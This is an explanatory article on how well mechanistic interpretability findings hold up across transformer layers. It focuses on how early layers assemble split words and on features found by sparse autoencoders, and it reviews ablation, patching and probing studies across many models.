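# How well interpretability findings have held up across transformer components and layers

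## The parts of a transformer and the tests a finding must pass

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current large language models are transformers. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the model's numerical weights, and nobody writes down what those weights compute. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work this out by studying a model's weights and its activations (the numbers it produces while processing a text) and connecting them with its behaviour.

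Researchers have published interpretability claims about every part of the transformer, from the first layers to the last. Many of these claims were first based on one model or a few, often small ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), criticizes hand-picked examples, missing comparisons with simple baselines, and a shortage of evidence that results can be reproduced. Judging which claims have survived later testing requires some knowledge of the transformer's parts and of the tests.

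### One token's path through the network

Take the prompt "The capital city of France is", which a competent model continues with "Paris". The model makes that prediction at the last token, "is", so that is the token to follow. The model first looks it up in an embedding matrix, which holds one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. This row becomes the starting value of the residual stream, the vector kept at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. If $x$ is the vector on entry to a layer, the layer updates it in two steps:

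$$x' = x + \text{attention}(x)$$
$$x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(x')$$

After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the vector. The unembedding matrix then turns it into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Some models differ slightly from this design. In Pythia, a family of open research models, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the MLP reads $x$ instead of $x'$.

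Because layers only ever add to the stream, its final value is a plain sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell\right)$$

Much interpretability work relies on this equation because it lets a researcher ask how much one component contributed to the score for "Paris". But later components use the outputs of earlier ones, so removing an early term also changes many of the later terms.

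The attention block consists of several attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to the current one. At "is", a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector at each position so far. It turns the matches into weights that sum to one, takes the weighted average of a third set of vectors (the values), multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the stream at "is". Attention is the only route between positions, so without it the vector at "is" could not contain anything about France. Once the weights are fixed, a head's output is a linear function of the vectors at those positions, which limits what it can compute. The best-known type of head is the induction head, which finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

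The MLP, or feed-forward block, works on each position separately, with the same weights everywhere:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Each MLP neuron is one hidden unit of this block. Its row of $W_1$ determines which vectors activate it, and its column of $W_2$ is what it adds to the stream when active. Input-side claims, about what activates a neuron, therefore need separate evidence from output-side claims, about how the neuron affects the model's output.

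Because $\sigma$ acts on each MLP neuron individually, the neurons are natural units of the computation, and Barez and colleagues describe the MLP's hidden layer as having a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such basis, since one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that reads or writes it to match, and get the same predictions. Researchers can therefore ask what a single neuron does, but in the residual stream they look for meaningful directions, because it makes little sense to ask what a single coordinate means.

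### A working map of depth

Early layers are roughly the first third of the network, final layers are the last tenth, and middle layers are those in between. In a 24-layer model, counting from 0, layers 0–7 are early, 8–21 are middle, and 22–23 are final.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) give the most widely applicable account of what happens across a model's layers. They deleted single layers or swapped two neighbouring ones, without retraining, at every depth in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models. The models retained 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy (how often the most probable token is the right one), but the harm varied greatly with depth. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model and spread the predicted probabilities widely over the vocabulary. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models,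 but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. Middle layers tolerated both changes, and swapping hurt less than deleting, which suggests that the order of neighbouring middle layers matters less than their presence.

Lad and colleagues combined this with other measurements across 16 models from five families, ranging from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and proposed four stages.

| Stage | Rough position | Proposed function | Main evidence |
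|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Combine the pieces of a split word, and closely linked words, into one representation | Attention concentrates on nearby tokens; deletion does severe harm |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the midpoint | Build features of meaning from context | Word senses are easiest to read off mid-network, while next-token guesses are still vague |
| Prediction ensembling | From about the midpoint | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens multiply, peaking at about 85% of depth |
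| Residual sharpening | About the last tenth | Remove unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens multiply; MLP outputs grow |

The four-stage account is a useful map, but some parts of it are better supported than others. The deletion results show a fragile beginning, a tolerant middle and, in some models, a fragile end, which makes at most three regions, not four. The stages get their names from other measurements, which are mostly correlational and sometimes weak. For the feature engineering stage, Lad and colleagues trained classifiers to tell from a layer's activations whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy peaks mid-network, but it ranges only from the low fifties to the low sixties per cent, and guessing would score about 50. They also concede that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer can contain several stages, and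 that individual tokens may take different paths.

Later work supports the finding that middle layers tolerate changes, but complicates what it means. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) separates two tests that researchers tend to conflate: copying one layer's weights over another's, and swapping the two layers' positions. It measures the change in predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. In GPT-2 Medium (24 layers, counted from 0), 98 of the 276 possible pairs scored below 0.10 on the copying test. The most interchangeable layers were 4 to 8, so the tolerant stretch begins well inside the first third of the network. Layers 0 and 1, by contrast, scored 2.60.

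Garcia deleted a layer from a larger model, Qwen3-8B. Perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by 9.6% when he chose the layer by the similarity of the layers' representations, and by 2.5% when he chose it by the exchange test. Lad and colleagues had used the same measure of representational similarity, CKA, to argue that layers fall into blocks with a shared computation. Garcia's result weakens that part of their case, because layers can score as similar on CKA without being able to replace each other.

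The choice of task also matters. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports layer-removal experiments in which shallow layers mattered most for likelihood and retrieval, and middle-to-deep layers for reasoning and generation. Lad and colleagues mainly tested next-token prediction on ordinary text. They saw a similar trend on three benchmarks, but those only require choosing among given answers or predicting the last word of a passage. A model that passes such tests with a middle layer missing might still fail at a long chain of reasoning.

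### Five tools

Deleting a layer is a large-scale case of ablation, which means replacing a component's output with zero or its average to see what depends on it. If ablating a certain head makes "Paris" less likely, the model was presumably using that head. But ablation can overstate or understate a head's importance. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes activations that all lie on a circle, so their average falls at the centre, a value that never occurs in normal use. The model may then fail because its later layers receive an unusual input, regardless of what the head normally does. Later layers also sometimes compensate for a missing component, which can make a useful head look useless.

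Activation patching means copying an internal activation from one run into another to see whether the output changes to match the first run. For example, a researcher can store the model's activations on the France prompt, then run it on "The capital city of Italy is" while overwriting one component's activation with the stored one. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the country. Researchers often report how much of the gap between the two runs the patch closes. If the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" is 4 on the France prompt, −4 on the Italy prompt, and 2 after the patch, the patch has closed 6 of 8 units, or 75%. Patching in this direction tests whether a component is sufficient to restore an answer, at least in part, while patching from the Italy run into the France run tests whether it is necessary.

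Both methods need a unit to intervene on, and neurons are often poor units because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. For example, two neurons can store three features if the features point in directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, the other two read −0.5, and ignoring negative values recovers the right answer. When two features are active at that strength, each reads only 0.5, so this works best for features that rarely occur together. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large models. Barez and colleagues point to work showing that neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

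A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and each direction it learns is a dictionary feature. For an activation $h$, the encoder produces a list of strengths $z$, most of them zero, and the decoder $D$ rebuilds the activation from them. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

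where the first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using too many features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. At the token "France", an SAE might rebuild a vector of a thousand numbers from one direction for countries and another for Europe. Nothing in this objective requires the features to be ones that the model itself uses, which is why researchers have to test them separately.

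Dictionaries can contain millions of features, far too many for people to label by hand, so researchers give a language model passages in which a unit is strongly active and ask for a description, such as "the colour blue". The auto-interpretability score measures how well that description predicts when the unit is active in other passages. It tests only what activates the unit. To call something a "blue" neuron, Barez and colleagues also require that changing its activation push the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts.

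### What counts as passing

The natural next step after finding a correlation is a causal intervention, and Barez and colleagues propose two ways to measure its effect. Necessity is the fraction of performance lost when a researcher ablates a set of components. Sufficiency is the fraction that remains when the researcher ablates everything else. Neither number means much by itself, because removing almost anything from a network does some harm, so Barez and colleagues recommend repeating the test on randomly chosen sets of components of the same size.

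Random components are one kind of null baseline. A stricter one is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing from text. If a method produces equally tidy features from that network, the tidiness of its features in a trained model is not evidence that they reflect something the model learned.

A claim must also be no broader than its evidence. Researchers have found a single direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests. This supports the claim that the direction influences refusal but, as Barez and colleagues note, it does not show that the direction is the model's entire representation of refusal, or the only such structure.

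Testing whether a finding replicates in another model requires deciding what counts as the same mechanism. Heads have no natural numbering within a layer, so head 1 of layer 3 in one model doesn't necessarily correspond to head 1 of layer 3 in another. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five respects in which two mechanisms may correspond. At minimum, the components must perform the same function. They may also sit at a similar depth, emerge at a similar point in training, connect to other components in a similar way, or occupy similar regions of weight or activation space. A finding can carry over in some of these respects but not others.

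Trott tested this on previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. He used four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine copies of each size trained on the same data from different random starting points. The heads appeared at similar times, after about 1,000 training steps (2 billion tokens), and a single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variance. The layer they formed in was much less consistent. In the smallest model they tended to form in one of two adjacent layers, depending on the copy, and agreement between sizes was low. Since layers varied even for such a simple behaviour in near-identical models, there is little reason to expect layer numbers to carry over between model families.

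These tests lead to one of three verdicts. A claim has held if later tests confirm it as stated, been narrowed if they confirm only a weaker form, perhaps for fewer models or with a smaller effect, and failed if they contradict it. Suppose someone studied one small Pythia model and claimed that previous-token heads form after about 2 billion tokens, always in the same layer. In Trott's data, the timing holds for Pythia models up to 410 million parameters. The claim about the layer fails, though the data support a weaker one, that later layers attend less to the previous token on average. The experiment gives no verdict on whether the heads improve the model's predictions, because Trott measured where the heads attend and did not ablate them.

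## How early layers assemble words from token pieces

One obvious use for Trott's previous-token heads is reading words that the tokenizer has split. Tokenizers keep common words whole and cut rarer ones into pieces by frequency, with little regard for meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which the tokenizer of Meta's open model Llama2-7B cuts into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Capitalization also affects the split, so "Hawaii" becomes two tokens and "hawaii" four. Because attention cannot draw on later positions, a model normally can't represent the whole word until it reaches the last piece.

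Detokenization, which combines token pieces into one representation of a word, is the first of Lad and colleagues' four stages, but the idea is older than their account. In 2022, researchers who had trained models with an unusual activation function, the softmax linear unit, noticed early MLP neurons that activated on the last piece of a split word. As Feucht and colleagues recount, other early neurons responded to the last token of a famous name, a compound word or a LaTeX command. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reported similar neurons in ordinary Pythia models for compounds such as "social security", though each neuron also responded to many unrelated phrases. These findings showed which inputs activated the neurons, but left open whether a model ever forms a vector for the whole word and whether anything later in the network depends on it.

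### What happens at the last piece

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the token at the current position or a neighbouring one from the residual stream. At the last piece of a split word or a multi-token name, accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell sharply within the early layers, but it did not at other positions. This happened in both Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, and Feucht and colleagues interpret this "erasure" as a trace of the model replacing the pieces with the word.

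They then tried to use erasure to find out which sequences a model treats as units. For a sequence of $n$ tokens running from position $p$ to position $q$, they defined the score

$$S = \frac{d_{q,q} + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\left(s_{t-1}\,d_{t,t-1} + s_{t-2}\,d_{t,t-2}\right)}{2n+1}$$

where $d_{t,u}$ is the drop, between layers 1 and 9 (counted from 0), in the probability that a probe at position $t$ gives to the true token at position $u$. The sign $s_u$ is $+1$ when position $u$ lies inside the sequence and $-1$ when it lies outside. A sequence therefore scores highly if its own pieces fade while its neighbours remain readable.

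This score recovered under 2% of the split words in the test documents for Llama2-7B and about 0.1% for Llama3-8B, whereas it would have recovered most of them if erasure marked every word. With Llama2-7B, it picked roughly 1,800 sequences out of Wikipedia text, of which 44.9% were split words or named entities. The figure for Llama3-8B was 5%. Erasure is clear on average but is a poor way to detect individual words. The probes are also linear, so a piece's identity could survive in a form they cannot detect.

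Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for the word itself. They took words that Llama2-7B normally receives as one token, split them at random, and compared the residual stream at the last piece with the input embedding of every token in the vocabulary. At layer 15, the closest embedding was that of the original word more than 80% of the time. (Their layer numbers run up to 32 in a 32-layer model, which implies counting from 1.)

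A word that the tokenizer always splits has no embedding of its own to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues copied the last piece's vector into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word, and checked whether the model wrote out all the original pieces. Vectors from layers 5–7 produced the right word in 64% of cases. Vectors from other layers sometimes worked when those failed, but for 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector did. The vectors that worked might still hold only a list of the pieces, though the erasure result makes that less likely, because the preceding pieces become hard to read at the last piece's position in much the same layers.

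Kaplan and colleagues measured attention in 5,571 two-token words. In the first two or three layers, the second token attended strongly to the first token, and then the attention weight fell by up to about 90%. They concluded that attention gathers the pieces and that MLPs then retrieve the whole word from an "inner lexicon" stored in their weights.

The attention half of this account has support from a method that involves no input text. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, examined the first attention layer of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers. At that point the stream at position $i$ contains only a token embedding $e_i$ and a position embedding $p_i$, which normalisation divides by a scale $\sigma_i$. For one head, the score that sets how much position $i$ attends to position $j$ is

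$$s_{ij} = \frac{(e_i+p_i)\,W\,(e_j+p_j)^{\top}}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j} + \frac{b\,(e_j+p_j)^{\top}}{\sigma_j}$$

where $W$ and $b$ come from the head's query and key weights. Multiplying this out gives six terms. One of them, $e_i W e_j^{\top}/\sigma_i\sigma_j$, measures the affinity between two tokens regardless of where they stand. Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token as "iens" and ranked all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary by this term. In head 7, "sap" came first and "Al" second, which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens".

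Across the vocabulary, head 7's affinities identified frequent two-token sequences with an AUROC of 0.88. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would give 0.5. The terms that depend only on position favour nearby tokens. So even before GPT-2 receives any text, its first layer is set up to attend from a word's ending to a likely beginning just before it. Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge that this is only part of the process. A token that is already a whole word need not be merged with its neighbour, and they have not found what switches the attention off for such tokens.

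### Separating attention from the MLP

This evidence suggested that both attention and the MLP help assemble words in early layers, but most of it was correlational. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) designed an experiment to separate the two components' contributions. They took words that the tokenizer can encode as a single token, such as "table", and forced the model to read them in two pieces, "ta|ble". They used the intact word as a reference for what the model should arrive at.

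Their measure of success is canonicity, the cosine similarity between two residual-stream vectors near the end of the network:

$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\left(h^{(30)}_{\text{last piece of split word}},\; h^{(30)}_{\text{intact word}}\right)$$

Busigin and Pinter count layers from 0, so layer 30 is the second-to-last of Llama2-7B's 32 layers. They avoid the final layer because it reshapes the vector to predict the next token. The split "po|or" scores 0.91, which means the model ends up with nearly the same vector as for "poor", while "err|or" scores only 0.48.

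Canonicity is useful only if it tracks what the model predicts next. Among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top prediction for the following token matched its prediction after the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. After "advance|d", which has low canonicity, the model's likely continuations include "raft" and "iet", which would make sense if the "d" were starting a new word, "draft" or "diet". However, a model might represent a split word by a different but equally usable vector, and canonicity would wrongly count that as a failure.

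Busigin and Pinter then built thousands of pairs, each with one successful and one failed split. In about half of the pairs, the last piece is the same, as in "po|or" and "err|or". The last position then starts with the same input in both runs, so any difference in the outcome must come from the first piece, through attention. In the other pairs, the first piece is the same, as in "fo|lder" (0.94) and "fo|od" (0.51). Attention then brings almost the same information to the last position in both runs, and the difference lies in what the model does with a different last piece.

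Busigin and Pinter then patched each component's activations at the last token piece from the successful run into the failed one, and measured how far this moved the result towards the successful word. A fully effective patch would turn the model's representation of "err|or" into its representation of "poor".

When the first piece differed, copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second block, counting from 0) closed 53% of the gap, more than copying any other single component at any layer. In one set of runs, this raised similarity to the successful word from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 for the successful split itself. Copying anything from the first block had no effect, so the useful information about the first piece had not yet arrived.

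When the first piece was shared, copying the same attention output closed 1% of the gap, while copying the layer 1 MLP output closed 53%. Copying the attention output changes almost nothing because it is nearly the same in both runs (the average cosine similarity is 0.95), so the 1% does not show that attention is unimportant for "fo|lder".

Pairs that share a first piece are needed because the "po|or" pairs cannot isolate the MLP. The MLP reads a stream to which attention has already added its output, so an MLP effect in the "po|or" pairs might just be attention's contribution passed along. A shared first piece rules this out. However, the MLP output copied from "fo|lder" also contains information about "lder" alone, and some of the 53% could come from that rather than from the combination of the two pieces. Busigin and Pinter's control, an MLP output from an unrelated word, closed 12% of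 the gap. A stricter control would use the output from another word ending in "lder".

Two other checks support the attention result. Attention moves information between neighbouring tokens in all text, so Busigin and Pinter ran the same patch on ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". It closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on a matching measure. The attention patch also raised the model's agreement with its top prediction for the intact word from 3.5% to 27.6%, compared with 60.4% for successful splits. Patching from an unrelated word barely changed this agreement.

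Three attention heads in layer 1 account for most of the effect. Head 27 alone closes 17% of the gap, and heads 24 and 28 together close 7%, but all three together close 39%, well above the sum. The effect comes almost entirely from the values these heads read at the first piece, and changing where they attend makes little difference. Their output has an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the embedding of the whole word. Attention therefore passes on a small signal specific to the first piece, which later computation has to turn into the word.

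The layer 1 MLP does only part of that computation. Setting its output at the last piece to zero lowers the canonicity of successful splits from 0.95 to 0.78, which is still far above the level of a failed split. Removing the layer 0 MLP has a similar effect, while removing any single MLP after layer 3 has almost none.

### Longer words and other models

Busigin and Pinter next forced words into as many as six pieces, using pairs that differ only in the first piece, such as "ant|ic|ipa|tion" and "part|ic|ipa|tion". They copied the whole residual stream at the last piece, layer by layer, and recorded the first layer at which the patch closed 80% of the gap. This was layer 2 for words split into two pieces and layer 6 for words split into six. The third piece adds about three layers, and each further piece adds less than one.

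The intermediate pieces relay information about the first piece to the last. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the stream at those positions with activations from the failed run, canonicity at the last piece fell by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. The tokens at the replaced positions were the same in both runs, so the drop must come from losing information those positions carried about the first piece. Each position matters for only two or three layers, and this window moves about one layer deeper with each position along the word. Disrupting all the intermediate positions together lowers canonicity by more than the sum of the separate drops, which suggests that one position can partly compensate for another.

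The order of the two stages, attention and then MLP, replicated in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, which came from eight families and had 410 million to 7.1 billion parameters. The depth of the stages varied with how each model represents word order. GPT-2 and similar models add a learned vector for each absolute position. Models with rotary embeddings (RoPE) rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that the match between two tokens reflects the distance between them. ALiBi lowers the attention score between two tokens in proportion to their distance. Busigin and Pinter put detokenization at 1 to 5 layers in RoPE models and 5 to 10 in models with learned positions. The table gives the first layer, counted from 0, at which patching the stream at the last piece closes 80% of the gap.

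| Position encoding | Models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | GPT-J-6B, Pythia (410M, 1B, 6.9B), Llama2-7B, Gemma-2-2B | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM-7B1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | GPT-2 (Large, XL), GPT-Neo-1.3B, OPT (1.3B, 6.7B) | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

The importance of layer 1 is therefore specific to Llama2-7B and some of its relatives. Patching the stream after layer 1 closes 60.5% of the gap in Llama2-7B but only 2.3% in GPT-2 XL. Assembly doesn't always finish early, either. BLOOM-7B1 takes until layer 17 of 30 to assemble a four-piece word. Trott's previous-token heads similarly kept the same function while their location varied.

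It is less certain whether position encoding causes the difference in depth. Grouping the models by size, training data, tokenizer or activation function does not produce the same groups, but no two of the twelve models differ only in position encoding. The closest to a fair comparison is between GPT-J-6B and GPT-Neo-1.3B, which share training data, tokenizer and activation function but differ in size as well as position encoding. They reach the 80% mark at layers 1 and 5, respectively.

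Busigin and Pinter suggest, but have not tested, that a head that has access to relative position can pick out the previous token in one step, whereas a model with learned positions must first work out which tokens are adjacent. Kamoda and colleagues' analysis is some evidence against this, because it shows that GPT-2's learned position vectors already make the first layer favour nearby tokens. However, favouring nearby tokens is a weaker ability than selecting exactly the previous one, and they studied a smaller GPT-2 than the two in the table.

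If early layers largely settle the outcome, it should be detectable there. Busigin and Pinter subtracted the average stream vector of the least successful fifth of splits from that of the most successful fifth, then scored other splits by how far they lay along this direction. At layer 2 of Llama2-7B, the score separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words inside Wikipedia sentences. Across the twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for words on their own and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences. Leaving out the middle three-fifths of the splits makes the task easier than it would be in practice, where many words are borderline. The splits are also artificial, even those inside natural sentences.

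### Does the MLP look words up?

Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLP's role as retrieval and support this with causal evidence. They split words such as "eating" into "eat|ing" and identified the MLP outputs, in about 5% of layers, that most resembled the whole word's embedding. When they removed those outputs, the share of words they could recover from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs had little or no effect.

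The test itself causes part of that drop, because the stream is a sum and removing the terms that point towards "eating" makes the total point less towards it. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by measuring a different word. They split the names of countries and asked the model for their capitals. Accuracy fell from 88% to 41% when they removed the MLP outputs that resembled the country's name, and to 74% when they removed random ones. MLP outputs in a few layers therefore do affect how well the model can later use a split word.

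Busigin and Pinter accept that the MLP is needed but reject the idea that it retrieves a stored entry. They multiplied the layer 1 MLP output by factors from 0 to 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at 1, then declined. They argue that this smooth curve rules out retrieval, which would produce a threshold or a step.

The experiment does not support such a strong conclusion, because it scales the MLP's output after the MLP has computed it. Even if the MLP had retrieved a stored vector for "poor" in an all-or-nothing step, adding half of that vector would move the residual stream half as far, and the curve could look just as smooth. A better test would change the input gradually, for instance by blending the signals from "po" and "err", and check whether the output changes gradually or jumps.

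Even a smooth response to the input would not exclude every form of lookup. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026), from a group at Stanford, describes a way to build an MLP that stores facts as pairs of keys and values. Given a query $q$, it returns approximately

$$\sum_i K(k_i, q)\, v_{f(i)}$$

where $K$ measures the similarity between the query and each stored key $k_i$, and $v_{f(i)}$ is the value that belongs to that key. When the query matches one key well, that key's value dominates the sum. This is lookup by design, yet nothing in it has to switch on or off abruptly. It is a construction and does not establish what trained models do. It does show that "continuous" and "lookup" are compatible descriptions. Kaplan and colleagues had in fact proposed a "soft" lexicon, which combines several vectors and may store a word in more than one layer.

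Work on names gives better evidence against the simplest kind of lookup. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how MLPs 2 to 6 (counted from 0) of a language model get from a two-token athlete's name to the athlete's sport. In the simplest scheme, individual neurons would detect a combination such as "Michael" followed by "Jordan" and write out the associated facts directly. To test this, the team measured how far a neuron's response to both tokens together exceeds what adding up their separate effects would predict:

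$$E(A \wedge B) - E(\neg A \wedge B) - E(A \wedge \neg B) + E(\neg A \wedge \neg B)$$

Here $A$ means that the first name is "Michael", $B$ that the surname is "Jordan", and $E$ is the average response. The quantity is zero if the neuron only adds the two tokens' effects. Among the neurons that acted most directly on the answer, the neuron's own nonlinearity produced a median of only about 23% of this excess. Earlier MLPs had computed the rest, which contradicts the one-step scheme. The team also considered a two-step version, in which some layers turn each name into a distinctive code and later layers look the code up. The strict form of this version also failed, because information about the sport built up fairly smoothly from layer to layer. They think a looser form may be partly right.

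The balance between composing words from their pieces and storing them whole may also differ between models and between words. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) ran the pieces of each word through a model separately, added their vectors, and tested whether a single rotation, fitted on other words, could map each sum onto the intact word's vector. The rotation worked well at nearly all depths in Aya-expanse and Gemma 2, and until the later layers in Falcon and Qwen2.5. In Llama 3 and 3.1 it worked only moderately at the embedding layer and then failed, which Peng and colleagues attribute to non-linear composition or memorisation. When they gave the Llama models both pieces together, so that attention could connect them, the match became strong in the middle layers.

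In all the models, words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared", fitted simple addition better than words like "limit". The pieces "li" and "mit" don't suggest the meaning of "limit", so the weights must somehow store what the combination means. A one-step table of separate entries seems unlikely, but the evidence doesn't yet show whether the models use a softer kind of lookup or a more general rule for combining pieces.

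### Naturally split words and other languages

Busigin and Pinter tested only English words that also exist as a single token. Rare words, technical terms and many names have no single-token form, so canonicity is undefined for them, even though these are the words for which detokenization matters most. Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test covers such words and shows that a usable word vector exists at the last piece, but it does not separate what attention and the MLP contribute to that vector. The work on other languages has the same limitation.

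Kaplan and colleagues then tested whether a model can use these vectors in place of the pieces. They added new tokens to Llama2-7B's vocabulary for words that it normally receives in pieces. They derived each new token's embeddings from the assembled vector at the last piece, using a linear mapping and a short training run that left the rest of the model unchanged. On Arabic Wikipedia, the model correctly predicted the new tokens 40.2% of the time, compared with 11.7% when the new embeddings were the average of the pieces' embeddings. Accuracy over all tokens was 53.2%, close to the original model's 53.5%, while averaging reduced it to 21.1%. The advantage was smaller on English Wikipedia, where accuracy on new tokens was 17.1%, compared with 7.1% for averaging.

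Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, extended this approach to fourteen languages, mainly with the model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some of these languages depend on detokenization far more than English. Odia, spoken in eastern India, needs about ten times as many tokens as English for the same content. Mehta and colleagues found that models often assemble a word in steps. In "L|ay|la", they could decode "Lay" at the second piece in the first layer and "Layla" at the last piece in the fifth layer. This fits the relays Busigin and Pinter found by intervention, but Mehta and colleagues only decoded activations, so they did not test whether the later merge depends on the earlier one.

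Their results varied by language. Embeddings from assembled vectors beat the alternatives for most languages in non-Latin scripts, by around 20 points for several. Averaging the pieces did best for languages in the Latin alphabet. Assembled vectors did poorly for languages that the model does not officially support, such as Amharic, and Mehta and colleagues suspect this is because the model's training data contained too little of them.

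Training seems to change how well a model assembles words. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning and found that early layers became better at assembling words in Arabic and German, but fragmentation increased in Chinese. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that even models given text one character at a time form word-level representations in their hidden states.

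## Token features and abstract features found by sparse autoencoders

In the experiments on split words, researchers chose words and then looked for them inside the model. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead learn features first, and researchers then try to find out what each one represents. In early layers, many of these features respond to a single token. Such features are the easiest to describe and check, but SAEs also find them in untrained networks.

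For an activation $x$, a standard SAE computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature has its own encoder weights, which determine when it is active, and its own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises the loss given earlier, reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries of $z$, as in the TopK version that Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained with $k = 32$.

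A low loss doesn't guarantee that an SAE's features explain anything. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature at a time, by having a feature for every possible activation.

### A word and a meaning

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) includes a random sample of features from Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers. One feature from the first layer (layer 0) responds to the token "Security". In each of its three strongest examples, such as "Journal of Cyber Security", no other token activates it. According to its machine-written description, it also sometimes responds to "oz".

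By comparison, *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature from layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers (counted from 0). The feature responds to words in several languages for adding something, including "added", "append" and "bolt on", which share a meaning but not a spelling. The final description excludes neighbouring ideas such as "extra" and "supplementary". Liu and colleagues used DAFI, a language model agent that proposes, tests and revises descriptions, and it needed five rounds to find this boundary.

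A researcher can check the "Security" feature by searching a text for that token and counting how often the feature is active there and elsewhere. The token's locations show where the feature should be active. For the "adding" feature, a person or a language model has to decide whether each passage fits the description, so a mismatch could come from a flaw in the feature, the description or the judge's decision.

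Liu and colleagues measured how much harder the boundary gets with depth. A language model wrote some prompts that fitted a feature's description and others that narrowly missed it. If $A$ is the share of fitting prompts that activate the feature and $B$ is the share of near misses that leave it inactive, the input score is

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{2AB}{A+B}$$

With 50 features per layer and before any descriptions were revised, $A$ fell from 0.920 at layer 0 to 0.864 at layer 24, and $B$ fell from 0.936 to 0.736. The input score therefore fell from about 0.93 to 0.79, mostly because more near misses activated the feature at layer 24.

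A feature's label can be wrong even when it is easy to check. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) gives the example of a feature that Neuronpedia, a public database of features, describes as "lasting, enduring, eternal states". Its strongest activations are consistently on the word "forever". Testing the feature on "permanent" and "endless" would show whether the broader label is justified.

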